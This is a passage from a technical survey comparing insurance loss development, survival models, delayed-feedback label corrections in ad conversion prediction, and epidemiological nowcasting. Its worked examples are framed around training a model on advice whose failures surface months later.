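With the same four cohorts as before, all of them are under observation in month 1, three in months 2 and 3, two in months 4 to 6, and one after that:

| Result | Cases | G | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in month 1 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
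| Failed in months 2–3 | 90 | 3/4 | 4/3 | 120 |
| Failed in months 4–6 | 60 | 1/2 | 2 | 120 |
| Failed in months 7–12 | 20 | 1/4 | 4 | 80 |
| Succeeded | 900 | 1/4 | 4 | 3,600 |

Without weights, the finished cases have a failure rate of 250 in 1,150, or 21.7%. With weights it is 400 in 4,000, or 10%.

*A likelihood-based approach for cure regression models* (2018) points out that this exchange has an advantage, because the analyst can check a censoring model directly against the data, whereas part of the delay remains hidden. A trainer already knows when the model gave its recommendations, and those dates determine most of the censoring.

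But the weights don't remove the need for old cases. If no cohort has reached twelve months, G(12) is zero and the weight is undefined. In the table, every confirmed success comes from the oldest cohort and counts four times, so the classifier learns what success looks like entirely from year-old advice. The method also ignores the evidence in younger silent cases. In Gaikwad's simulations, censoring weights reached the right answer with enough data, but soft labels did better at every sample size. (Advertising systems that train continuously use other importance weights, which correct provisional labels.)

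### Competing events

Some cases end with what statisticians call a competing event, which makes the event being tracked impossible. A borrower who repays a loan early can no longer default on it, and a client who sells an investment after three months can't lose money on it later.

Suppose 200 of the 950 clients with no failure by month 3 abandon the recommendation at that point. If the remaining 750 fail at the usual rate, there will be about 39 more failures, for a total of 89, or 8.9%, which is how often the advice failed in practice. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats the 200 as censored gives 10%, which is how often the advice would have failed if everyone had kept following it, provided that those who left were no different from those who stayed. A trainer judging the advice itself probably wants the second figure, but can't confirm from the records that the two groups were alike.

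Cure models can include several kinds of event. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) reviews versions that estimate the chance that each event ever happens and its timing. With two events, a case with neither event by age a contributes 1 − p₁F₁(a) − p₂F₂(a) to the likelihood, where pᵢ is the chance that event i ever happens and Fᵢ(a) is the chance that it happens by age a if it ever does. For both events, it is then hard to separate the chance that the event ever happens from its timing.

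### When the delay depends on the quality

Clients may stop reporting because the advice is going badly. The same records are then consistent with very different failure rates, as with the clients who never report back in Han's example. *Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models* (2025) cites a 1975 result that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to determine from such data how dropout and the event are related. It adds that the field has no widely accepted way to evaluate models without bias in this situation.

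Analysts can assume a copula, a formula for how strongly two times depend on each other. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) describes the Clayton and Frank copulas, in which a single number sets the strength of the dependence. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models* (2024) estimates that strength together with the cured share, but only by assuming a formula for every part of the model. A trainer could try several strengths and see whether the ranking of recommendations changes.

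Bad advice can also take longer to fail. In the earlier example of two kinds of advice, with failure rates of 10% and 15%, all of the better kind's failures are visible at month 3 and none of the worse kind's are. With equal numbers of each, 40% of all eventual failures are visible by then. If the trainer uses that 40% to scale up the visible failures of both kinds, the estimated failure rates are 25% for the better advice and zero for the worse. With a separate delay curve for each kind, a case of the worse kind that hasn't failed by month 3 correctly keeps its full 15% chance of failure. But the trainer can estimate those curves only for kinds of advice that already have closed cohorts.

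Training itself can make this worse. Suppose a model starts giving advice that still fails 10% of the time, but only 20 failures per 1,000 cases are visible at month 3 instead of 50. A trainer using the old delay curve will estimate a failure rate of 4% and reward the change, although the failures are only taking longer to appear. The trainer won't see the error until enough of the later failures arrive, and by then the model may have trained on it for several more months.

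## Training at once and correcting the labels later

Large advertising companies train on examples right away, before the outcomes are known, and correct the labels later. Their models predict how likely a person is to click on an ad or buy the product, and the companies use those predictions to decide which ads to show and how much to bid for space. An outdated model loses money immediately because campaigns, prices and shoppers change from hour to hour. Twitter engineers report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that delaying updates by even five minutes could badly harm their model's performance.

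Many purchases come long after the click. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 42% of conversions in the Criteo data happened within half an hour, 61% within a day and 81% within a week. The rest took up to 30 days. A company must therefore choose a waiting window, the time between a click and its first use in training. A short window keeps the examples fresh but produces many false negative labels, which a longer wait would reduce. The company also sets an attribution window, after which a purchase no longer counts.

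In the running example, failures replace conversions, and the attribution window is twelve months. Chapelle's likelihood and TWICE model the delay, while most of the methods below use importance weights instead.

### Weighting false negatives

Twitter's system trains on each ad as soon as a user sees it, with the label "no click". If the user clicks later, the system adds a second copy with the label "click". In the running example, a cohort would enter training as 1,000 successes, and 100 failures would follow over the year. The failure rate in the training data would be 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%, because each failed recommendation also appears once as a success.

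The correction gives each failure a weight of 1 and each record with no failure a weight of 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of failure. With p at 10%, the 1,000 successes count as 900, which gives the correct rate of 100 in 1,000. The trainer doesn't know p, so the method uses the model's current prediction. If that prediction is 5%, the first round gives 100 / 1,050, or 9.5%, the next gives 9.95%, and the estimate converges to 10%. (Twitter's original formula also multiplied both weights by 1 + p, and a later supplement removed this factor.)

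A variant called calibration trains without weights and corrects the predictions afterwards. If the model predicts b, the corrected rate is b / (1 − b), so a prediction of 9.1% becomes 10%.

Both versions assume that the late results arriving now match those still to come from today's outputs. This is roughly true in a steady stream, where failures from older cohorts substitute for the missing failures of the newest one, but it is false for a single young cohort. At month 3 the training data contain 1,000 successes and 50 failures. Both versions estimate a 5% failure rate, the same as counting every output without a reported failure as a success, because they correct a false negative label only after the failure has arrived.

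Twitter tested the methods on 668 million video ads, measuring how much each model reduced the prediction loss compared with always predicting the average click rate. The reduction was 7.8% without correction, 12.1% with Chapelle's likelihood, and about 13.5% with either weighting or calibration. In a separate test, weighting with no wait gave 11.5%, only slightly better than the 11.2% from waiting nine hours, which was long enough for most clicks to arrive. Waiting one hour gave 8.0%.

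### Feedback-shift weights

Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, correct for events that have not arrived yet. They weight each example by the probability of its label among final outcomes, divided by the probability of that label in the current records. In the notation used earlier, this gives:

weight of a visible failure = p / (pF) = 1/F

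weight of a silent case = (1 − p) / (1 − pF)

At month 3 of the running example, F is 0.5 and p is 0.1. Each visible failure gets a weight of 2, which is the insurers' development factor, and each silent case gets 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947. The 50 visible failures then count as 100 and the 950 silent cases count as 900, so the estimated failure rate is 10%.

The trainer must estimate both weights. Yasui and colleagues do this by setting a deadline before the actual training date and checking which cases converted only after it. One classifier learns from the conversions how likely each was to be visible by the deadline. Another learns how likely a case that had not converted by the deadline was to remain unconverted. The method assumes that delays have not changed since the deadline, that enough time has passed for nearly all late events to arrive, and that the mix of cases is the same in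 training and in use. For Criteo's 30-day conversions, a deadline seven days before training violated the second assumption, but the results were stable for deadlines one to seven days before training.

On the Criteo data, these weights gave a prediction loss of 0.393, compared with 0.399 for Chapelle's model and 0.408 for a model with no correction. Training with the weights took about 2 hours, while training Chapelle's model took 140.

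In *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) updated the models every hour and tested each one on the following hour. Feedback-shift weights did much worse in this test. Their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random click that converts above one that doesn't, was 0.829. Chapelle's model scored 0.813, and a model with no correction scored 0.838. Yang and colleagues think feedback-shift weights scored low because the method never goes back to a click that converts later, so the model misses many of the rare positive examples.

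### Waiting briefly and sending late results again

Yang and colleagues combine a short wait with later correction. Their system waits, trains on each click with its provisional label, and adds a second copy if a conversion arrives afterwards. Let d be the chance that a case's event comes after the wait, which is p(1 − F), or 0.05 with a three-month wait in the running example. The weights are:

weight of a failure = 1 + d

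weight of a silent case = (1 + d) × (1 − p) / (1 − pF)

Apart from the shared factor 1 + d, a silent case has the same weight as in Yasui and colleagues' method. A failure counts once instead of twice, because late failures will themselves enter the training data.

This makes the method less dependent on a correct estimate of the delay. In the earlier case, where failures become slower to appear and only 20 are visible at month 3 instead of 50, feedback-shift weights based on the old delays again give 4% when the true rate is 10%. Yang and colleagues' weights give a worse estimate at first, 2%, but it rises to 9.7% once the other 80 failures appear.

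A wait of about 15 minutes worked best on the Criteo data, by which time only 35% of conversions were visible. Shorter waits did slightly worse, and waits of more than an hour did clearly worse. With the best wait, the method closed 36% of the AUC gap between a model with no correction and one that received the true labels immediately. On data from Taobao, it closed 50%.

Sending only the late conversions again has a side effect. If a kind of advice fails 15% of the time, always after the wait, then 1,000 recommendations produce 1,150 training records. Advice that only fails early produces 1,000, so the model sees too much of the late-failing kind. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, avoid this with a method called DEFER, which sends every case again with its final label, including the confirmed negatives. Each case then appears exactly twice, and the weights become:

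weight of a failure = p / (p − d/2)

weight of a record with no failure = (1 − p) / (1 − p + d/2)

The table applies all four sets of weights to one cohort of the running example. The last column shows when the estimate reaches 10%.

| Method | Failure records × weight | Other records × weight | Weighted failure rate | Correct from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative weighting, no wait | 100 × 1 | 1,000 × 0.9 | 100 / 1,000 | Month 12 |
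| Feedback-shift weights at month 3 | 50 × 2 | 950 × 0.947 | 100 / 1,000 | Month 3 |
| Elapsed-time sampling, three-month wait | 100 × 1.05 | 950 × 0.995 | 105 / 1,050 | Month 12 |
| DEFER, three-month wait | 150 × 1.333 | 1,850 × 0.973 | 200 / 2,000 | Month 12 |

DEFER's drawback is that half of its training records are as old as the attribution window. Gu and colleagues found that it worked best on Criteo when they sent the negatives again after only three days, although some of those clicks would still convert. With this setting, it closed 90% of the AUC gap between a frozen model, which stops learning after its initial training, and a model with immediate true labels. Elapsed-time sampling closed 84%. In Chen and colleagues' test on Criteo, elapsed-time sampling did better, closing 46% of the gap compared with 39% for DEFER. They suggest that month-old negatives held DEFER back.

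### Separate corrections for four types of label

Chen and colleagues object that the earlier methods still train on every false negative as a real negative, only with a lower weight. Their method, DEFUSE, distinguishes four types of record: immediate positives, late positives, real negatives and false negatives. Real and false negatives look the same, so a separate model estimates the probability z that a case with no positive label is a false negative. DEFUSE then counts that case as both a positive, with weight z × d, and a negative, with weight (1 − z) × (1 + d). Immediate positives get a weight of 1 + d and late positives a weight of 1.

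In the running example with a three-month wait, z is the 5.3% chance of later failure calculated earlier. The weighted failures total 105, with 52.5 from immediate positives, 50 from late ones and 2.5 from silent cases. The weighted successes total 945. Elapsed-time sampling gives the same totals, and the algebra works out the same way for any p and F. So if the trainer knew all the probabilities, the two methods would be equally unbiased, and any advantage of DEFUSE must come from how it behaves when the probabilities are only estimates.

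That advantage was small but fairly consistent. DEFUSE closed 52% of the gap on Criteo, compared with 46% for elapsed-time sampling. The figure rose to 62% when Chen and colleagues supplied it with the identities of the false negatives among the silent cases, information that no real system could have. They also built a version that predicts early and late conversions separately, because labels for early ones are already correct when the wait ends. This version did better for attribution windows of up to a week and worse for longer ones.

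### Editing the trained model

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions*, leave the training data alone and adjust the model's parameters when late labels arrive. An influence function estimates how the parameters would have differed if certain training examples had been different:

change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹ × (1/n) × Σ (gradient with the old label − gradient with the new label)

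The sum runs over the corrected examples, and n is the number of training examples. A gradient measures how strongly an example pushes on each parameter, and H, the Hessian matrix, measures how sharply the training loss curves. A given push moves the parameters less when the loss curves more sharply. Inverting H directly is impractical for a large model, so Ding and colleagues compute the change in the parameters by solving an equivalent optimization problem on small batches of data.

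The formula is accurate only for small changes. In the running example at month 3, a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of failure, has learned a failure rate of 5%. If 5 of the 1,000 labels change to failures, the formula gives 5.52% and retraining gives 5.50%. If all 50 missing failures arrive, the formula gives 13.1%, but the correct rate is 10%.

In tests on Criteo with four model designs, the method closed 80% to 88% of the AUC gap between an uncorrected model and one retrained with the labels that had arrived. The adjustment took 14.8 seconds, compared with about 22 minutes to train the original model. The method needs access to the full training set, and Ding and colleagues have not yet tested it live. It also can't account for events that haven't arrived yet, since it uses only labels that have already changed.

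### Live tests

Several companies have tested these methods on real traffic, but against different alternatives.

| Method and company | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative weighting, Twitter | Late clicks added without weights | Revenue per thousand ad requests +55%, click rate +23% |
| Feedback-shift weights, CyberAgent | No correction | Conversions +31%, spending +28% |
| Elapsed-time sampling, Taobao | Best earlier method | Conversion rate +0.7%, sales +1.8% |
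| DEFER, Alibaba | Frozen model | Conversion rate +8.5% |

Alibaba also reports a 2.28% higher conversion rate from the version of DEFUSE with separate predictions. The gains of 55% and 31% are large because the earlier models' predictions were much too low. Twitter's week-long test also ignored advertisers' budgets, which would limit the gain in normal use. At CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, the cost per conversion fell by only 2% over 14 days, which could be chance. The corrected model mostly predicted higher conversion rates, bid more and bought more ads at about the same value. The smaller gains at Taobao are better evidence of how much one correction improves on another.

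One of Twitter's methods failed only when it went live. Its positive-unlabelled loss treats silent cases as unlabelled, and when a click arrives, it adds a positive example and subtracts the earlier negative one. For a predicted click probability f, each late click therefore adds this to the loss:

−log f + log(1 − f)

This gives the right totals, since subtracting 100 of the 1,000 successes in the running example leaves 900. But the expression falls without limit as f approaches 1, so a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by assigning probabilities ever closer to 1 to clicks already in its training data. In the offline test, this loss did as well as weighting and calibration. In the live test, it raised revenue by 37% and then diverged after two days. The Twitter engineers could see this quickly because most clicks arrive within hours. If outcomes took a year to arrive, they would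 have to detect the problem from the model's predictions.

### Totals that grow

Li and colleagues studied shopping totals, which grow with each purchase, much like insurance claims grow over time. Their benchmark, TRACE (unrelated to the credit assignment paper of the same name), covers 7.16 million clicks on Taobao, 54% of which led to more than one purchase.

The benchmark gives one of the clearest measurements of the value of fresh data. Training on partial totals ranked clicks better than waiting a week for complete ones, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055. Waiting was hardly better than using a frozen model, which scored 0.8035. A model that received the final totals at the first purchase, which is impossible in practice, reached 0.8168, so incomplete labels barely harmed the ranking. They harmed the predicted amounts more. The model trained on partial totals came within 20% of the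 true amount for 25.0% of clicks, compared with 25.6% for the model that waited. The comparison slightly overstates the harm from old labels, because the model that waited updated only once a day.

Li and colleagues' own system, READER, scales up each partial total before training on it. One part of the system, the calibrator, predicts log(1 + final total) − log(1 + visible total) from the details of the click, the time since the click and the number of purchases so far. This is close to a separate development factor for each click. Another part predicts the chance r that the shopper will buy again, and the training label is a mixture:

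label = (1 − r) × visible total + r × scaled-up total

For a shopper who has spent 100 yuan, with a scaled-up total of 200 and an r of 0.6, the label is 160. After seven days, the system trains on the actual total. It also partly reverses the effect of the last provisional label, which is usually too high because the calibrator still predicts more spending after the final purchase.

READER reached an AUC of 0.8235 and came within 20% of the true amount for 26.1% of clicks. Scaling up the labels reduced the average error in the amounts by about 9% but barely changed the ranking, raising the AUC from 0.8161 to 0.8180. Most of the improvement in ranking came from training on the actual totals after seven days, so final outcomes were still useful even though the system had already learned from estimates of them.

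### Purchases that end in refunds

Refunds need a separate correction, because they turn positive labels into negative ones. Luo and colleagues split the problem into two predictions:

net conversion rate = conversion rate × (1 − refund rate)

In their test, a model that predicted the net rate directly overestimated it by 24%, while one that made two separate predictions overestimated it by 4%. The two models ranked almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.7514 and 0.7525. Luo and colleagues explain that the direct model can't distinguish a click with no purchase from a refunded purchase, although these come from very different shoppers.

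Their full system, TESLA, has one waiting window for purchases and another for refunds, and applies Yang and colleagues' weights at each stage. It closed 12 percentage points more of the AUC gap than the best rival method. A trainer could use the same structure for an investment adviser. If 40% of recommended investments gain in their first year and 25% of those later lose the gain, the lasting success rate is 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%. The trainer could update the 40% from fairly recent advice and would need much older advice only for the 25%.

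Luo and colleagues also found that shoppers who frequently convert tend to do so quickly, and that those who frequently ask for refunds also ask sooner. A single delay curve for all shoppers would therefore be wrong for both groups.

### From days to months

Chen and colleagues provide the best comparison of short and long delays. They ran the same methods on the Criteo data with attribution windows of one day and 30 days. The table shows how far each method closed the AUC gap between a frozen model and one given the true labels immediately.

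| Method | One-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional labels, never corrected | 53% | −108% |
| False-negative weighting | 33% | 36% |
| DEFER | 94% | 39% |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 92% | 46% |
| DEFUSE | 95% | 52% |

With the one-day window, the best corrections almost eliminated the effect of the delay, and even training on uncorrected labels was better than no new training. With the 30-day window, the best method closed only about half the gap, and training on uncorrected labels was far worse than no new training. The one-day task is also easier because it counts every later purchase as no conversion. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a method that works well over a day will work as well over a year.

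Yang and colleagues' 15-minute optimum is a poor guide for slower-changing fields such as medicine, because it comes from a market where new campaigns appear constantly and from tests that each cover only the next hour. The correction can also go out of date. Yang and colleagues suggest training the classifiers used to compute their weights on data delayed by 30 days, to make sure the labels are correct. For advice that takes twelve months to judge, those classifiers would have to be trained on year-old cases.

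These systems also predict how people will respond to ads, whereas an adviser model changes its own advice as it trains. Late failures therefore often come from advice that an earlier version gave. In the earlier example, the new version has a failure rate of 15% instead of 10%, and 30 failures are visible after one month. Feedback-shift weights multiply these by 5 and correctly give 15%. False-negative weighting, applied to the new version separately, gives 3%, so the new version looks far safer than the old one. In advertising, most of the missing events would arrive within a day or so and correct the estimate. Here the new version would still look safer at month 3, with 75 visible failures, and the estimate would not reach 15% until month 12.

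## Where the three methods agree and where they part

Loss development, survival models and delayed-label corrections all deal with data in which some results are visible and others are still to come. All three do this using the share developed, F(a).

### One cohort, three calculations

At month 3 of the running example, 50 of the 1,000 recommendations have failed and F(3) is 0.5.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated failures |
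|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | 50 visible failures × a factor of 2 | 100 |
| Feedback-shift weights | 50 visible failures, each with a weight of 2 | 100 |
| Soft labels | 50 visible failures + 950 silent cases × 0.0526 | 100 |

For a whole cohort with a known F, the three methods agree whatever the numbers, because each amounts to dividing the visible failures by F. With 60 visible failures and F = 0.5, all three would give 120. For soft labels, suppose a share p of all cases will fail. Then a share pF of all cases has failed visibly and 1 − pF is silent. Each silent case gets a label of p(1 − F) / (1 − pF), so together the silent cases add p(1 − F), which brings the total back to p.

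The three methods also share any error in F, so the slower reporting that lowered the chain ladder's projection to 80 would lower the other two to 80 as well. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the estimate is right. Chance also affects them equally. The visible count typically varies by about 7, so the estimate varies by about 14.

The methods differ in how they account for the 50 missing failures. The chain ladder adds them to the cohort's total without assigning them to any case. Weighting counts each visible failure twice, so the trained model makes predictions as if late failures resembled early ones. Soft labels spread the missing failures over the cases that have not yet shown a failure, according to the model's predicted risk for each.

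### Hazards in reversed time

The chain ladder and survival analysis are closely linked ways of estimating F. In 2017 Munir Hiabu showed that each chain-ladder factor corresponds to a hazard estimated with time reversed. The two methods use different records, however. A Kaplan-Meier estimate requires a list of all the recommendations, while the chain ladder uses only the failures.

A file that contains only failures is truncated on the right, because a young cohort's slower failures are not in it yet. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (Bischofberger, Hiabu and Isakson, 2020) explains how reversing time solves this. If the slowest failure takes twelve months, reversed time is twelve minus the number of months to failure, so a failure after two months has a reversed time of 10. A three-month-old cohort can show only failures with a reversed time of 9 or more, so it comes under observation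 at 9. The truncation is now on the left, as with patients who join a medical study after it has begun. Survival analysts handle this by counting each case only from the time it enters.

The reversed hazard h for a period is the number of failures in that period divided by all failures up to its end:

| Months | Failures in the period | Failures by its end | Reversed hazard, h | 1/(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
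| 7–12 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 4–6 | 30 | 80 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 2–3 | 30 | 50 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The last column contains the chain ladder's link ratios, which are the reciprocals of 1 − h. For each period, 1 − h is the share of failures visible by the end that were already visible at the start, such as 50/80 for months 4 to 6. Multiplying 1 − h over the periods after month 3 gives 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is F(3). The chain ladder therefore calculates F the same way the Kaplan-Meier method calculates survival.

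The relationship also holds when the analyst combines cohorts. In the small triangle used earlier, cohort A grew from 50 to 80 failures between months 3 and 6, and cohort B grew from 40 to 80. The reversed hazard h is (30 + 40) / (80 + 80) = 0.4375, and 1/(1 − h) is 1.78, the volume-weighted link ratio. Cohort C is only three months old, so it has not entered observation for that period and doesn't count. If the outcome is an amount of money, Bischofberger and colleagues weight each payment by its size.

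Their result is an approximation that improves as the periods get shorter and the data grow. In *Replicating and extending chain-ladder via an age-period-cohort structure on the claim development*, Pittarello, Hiabu and Villegas (2025) found an exact version for ordinary triangles. They divide the new failures by the earlier failures plus half of the new ones. For months 4 to 6, this rate μ is 30 / (50 + 15) = 0.46, and the link ratio is (2 + μ) / (2 − μ) = 1.6. Demographers use the same formula for death rates, so Pittarello and colleagues could apply mortality models that include calendar-year effects, which the chain ladder leaves out. These models did better than comparable models of claim amounts in most of the tests.

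Reversing time also leads to a more believable assumption about how cohorts develop. In Mack's model, the expected next total is a multiple of the current one. Bischofberger and colleagues object that no future payment can then be independent of past ones. For claim counts, their model assumes that claims are independent and that the delay is unrelated to the accident date. A trainer could accept these assumptions without believing that failures in month 2 cause failures in month 8. But they still rule out a change in how quickly clients report. Wide periods can also introduce bias, because claims in the same cell have had different lengths of time to develop.

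### Development factors as sampling weights

Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2024), in *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting*, connect the chain ladder to survey sampling. They treat all the payments an insurer will eventually make as a population, and the payments so far as a sample from it. Survey statisticians weight each member of a sample by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a person with a one in four chance counts as four people. If payment i has size Yᵢ and a chance πᵢ of having appeared by now, the estimated final total is:

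Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ

Suppose that all payments from cohorts of the same age have the same chance, F, of being visible. The weight then moves outside the sum, leaving the visible total divided by F, which is the chain-ladder projection. If delays also don't change over time, the insurer can estimate F from older cohorts, and the link ratio from month 3 to month 6 is F(6) / F(3) = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The insurer's factor of 2 at month 3 is therefore the same correction as the advertiser's weight of 2 on each visible failure.

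If cases differ in how quickly they fail, each can have its own weight. Suppose a model gives 500 recommendations of each of two kinds. The first kind fails 10% of the time, with 80% of its failures visible by month 3. The second kind fails 15% of the time, with only 40% of its failures visible by then.

| Kind of advice | Visible failures | Estimated rate with one shared factor | Estimated rate with separate factors |
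|---|---|---|---|
| Fails quickly | 40 | 14.3% | 10% |
| Fails slowly | 30 | 10.7% | 15% |
| Total failures | 70 | 125 | 125 |

Both columns of estimates give the correct total, but the estimates made with the shared factor put the two kinds of advice in the wrong order. An insurer that only needs to set a reserve could accept this error, but a trainer using those estimates would reward the worse advice.

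Separate weights become unstable when the chance of having seen a failure is small. If that chance is 2%, a single early failure counts as 50. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues describe a standard remedy called trimming, which replaces very small chances with larger ones. Raising 2% to 10% would reduce the weight to 10, but the estimate would then tend to be too low, so they recommend trimming only when the result is sensitive to these chances. (Actuaries address the same problem with a prior, as in Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method.)

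### Filling in the missing failures

Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay*, make the connection with soft labels and point out that the same records are both censored and truncated. At month 3, the cohort's final number of failures is censored, because the trainer knows only that it is at least 50. The delays of those 50 failures are truncated, because none can be longer than three months.

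Their method applies the EM algorithm to whole cohorts, and each round updates both the totals and the delay pattern. Verbelen and colleagues prove that if every cohort has the same delay pattern, the result is identical to the chain ladder's. With F held fixed, each round is:

new total = visible + old total × (1 − F)

This is Bornhuetter and Ferguson's formula with the old total as the prior. If the starting total is the 50 visible failures, the next estimates are 75, 87.5 and 93.75, and they converge to 100. If it is a prior of 80, the first round gives the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate of 90 and the second gives Benktander's 95. So for a single cohort, the two actuarial methods are the EM algorithm stopped after one or two rounds, while the prior still has some influence.

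### Counting infections before the reports arrive

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many people have recently fallen ill, because test results and hospital reports take days or weeks to arrive. They call this kind of estimation nowcasting, since the events have already happened. Counts for the latest days are always incomplete, so an epidemic can appear to be shrinking when it isn't. According to *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox for tracking epidemics, epidemiologists took one of their methods from actuarial work published in 1986. The method estimates delays with reversed-time hazards, and they applied it first to HIV/AIDS and later to Ebola and COVID-19.

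*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned the chain ladder into a standard tool for public health agencies. If 4 cases have been reported for a given day, and 40% of a day's cases have usually been reported by this point, the tool estimates a total of 4 / 0.4 = 10. To measure uncertainty, it repeats the calculation for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, and compares the results with what was reported later.

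The researchers tested the tool on COVID-19 hospitalizations in Germany, making a new estimate every day from November 2021 to April 2022. Its 95% ranges contained the later count 96% of the time, and its 50% ranges did so 55% of the time, but Meyers found that Mack's ranges for payments plus adjusters' estimates were too narrow. Some German reports took months to arrive, but the researchers counted only those that came within 40 days, so they had far more past errors to learn from than a trainer whose outcomes take a year would have.

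The German data also show that applying a delay curve to a group with different delays can increase error. Reports on children under five arrived after 3.7 days on average, and those on people aged 35 to 59 after 5.9 days. The tool's error score penalizes both wide ranges and ranges that miss. When the tool used national delays and past errors for the youngest group, this score became 2.28 times as high, mainly because the tool predicted too many cases. Across all age groups, the score rose by 14%. A trainer who applies the delay curve from ordinary advice to advice whose failures appear sooner would overestimate those failures in the same way.

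Johnson and colleagues then compared the tool with other models on norovirus cases in England during the winter of 2023–24:

| Method | Error score relative to the chain ladder |
|---|---|
| Regression model with smooth trends and weekday effects | 0.65 |
| Bayesian model of the epidemic and its delays | 0.89 |
| Chain ladder | 1.00 |
| Chain ladder fitted separately to each weekday, about a year of data | 1.26 |
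| Chain ladder fitted separately to each weekday, 11 weeks of data | 1.51 |
| Last week's counts carried forward | 2.29 |

The chain ladder clearly beat the naive method, but more detailed models did better still. Fitting each weekday separately had reduced the error by 7% in Germany. In England it made the results worse, apparently because it required older data and the delays had since changed.

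### Where the methods part

The four fields differ mostly in the records they have and in what they want from them.

| | Loss development | Survival models | Delayed-label corrections | Nowcasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cases on record | Not needed | Usually needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Outcome | Counts or amounts | Whether and when an event happens | Mostly yes or no | Counts |
| Main result | Cohort totals | Risks for groups or single cases | Predictions for single cases | Daily or weekly totals |
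| Prior expectation | Common for young cohorts | Optional | Seldom explicit | In Bayesian models |
| Stated uncertainty | Standard error of the reserve | Confidence intervals | Seldom given | Ranges, often tested on past data |
| Updating | Usually quarterly or yearly | When the analyst refits the model | Hourly or continuous | Daily or weekly |
| Main measure of success | Accurate totals | Accurate risks and ranking | Ranking and accurate probabilities | Accurate recent counts |

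A trainer with only a complaints file can project 100 failures from the 50 visible at month 3. To calculate a failure rate, the trainer also needs the total number of recommendations, which is 1,000. Learning which features distinguish good advice from bad further requires the details of the recommendations that have drawn no complaint.

The methods stop being equivalent when totals can fall. If 100 apparent successes shrink to 90, the link ratio is 0.9, and the chain ladder can still scale the total down. But the reversed hazard would be −0.11 and the corresponding sampling chance would be above 1, both of which are impossible. Advertisers instead predict purchases and refunds separately. In *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023), a model that predicted net purchases directly did worse than every method that predicted the two separately.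 Johnson and colleagues list downward revisions among the problems that nowcasting methods don't yet handle properly.

*Follow the Prophet* (2021) notes that Chapelle's likelihood, its more flexible successor and feedback-shift weights are all hard to use in systems that train continuously. An insurer that updates its claims triangle quarterly doesn't have this problem.

Some of these differences are habits that each field could change. Advertisers could take their delay curves from observed link ratios instead of assuming a formula. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) found Chapelle's model somewhat unstable on a public dataset and attributed this to the model's assumption of exponential delays. Advertisers could also use priors for new campaigns, as actuaries do for young cohorts, and test their uncertainty estimates on past dates, as epidemiologists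 do. Survival analysts could use a prior for ages that no case has reached.

Insurers could make more use of details about each claim. Hiabu and colleagues fit the reversed hazard with a regression, a neural network or boosted decision trees, and convert it into development factors that vary with the type of claim and the accident date. Actuaries can compare these directly with their usual factors. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2025) puts similar models inside the EM algorithm, and boosted trees worked best on Argentinian COVID-19 reports. Insurers have been slow to adopt such methods. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which over 90% relied mainly on the chain ladder or its variants, and almost none used claim-level models.

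### Comparing them on the same data

Verbelen and colleagues compared some of these methods on a European insurer's liability claims from January 2000 to August 2004. At the end of that period, 2,047 claims were still unreported, and their model predicted 2,056. They then tested it alongside several other models on evaluation dates throughout the preceding year. A chain ladder with yearly totals performed well overall but could not show in which weeks the claims would arrive. A model with a separate parameter for each day was much less stable. It predicted 96,995 unreported claims after one claim happened and reached the insurer on the same Sunday, which was extremely rare.

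This study covers actuarial and nowcasting models, while the advertising tests described earlier compare survival models with importance weights. None of these studies compares all three methods on the same cases. A full comparison would need a record of every output, including those with no result, with the date of each result and follow-up beyond the longest delay. It would also need the records as they stood on each past date. Johnson and colleagues had to use a final, cleaned version of the German data because nobody had systematically archived the daily versions. But they judged each estimate against the data available 40 days later, so that older estimates weren't compared with a more complete count than newer ones.

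The methods must also predict the same quantity before their results can be compared. A chain-ladder projection can include claims that nobody has reported yet, while many single-case models cover only known claims. Avanzi and colleagues therefore removed the unreported claims from the chain-ladder total before comparing it with their own model. Claims reported late tend to be larger, so the researchers had to adjust the average claim size as well as the number of claims.

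A useful test would score totals, rankings and uncertainty ranges separately, and include periods in which the delays or the mix of cases changed. A first attempt could use the Criteo advertising data, which include the times of both clicks and purchases, so a researcher could total the events into a triangle. But purchases in those data arrive within 30 days, so the test would show little about how the methods perform under changes over a year.

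## Replacing the late outcome with early signals

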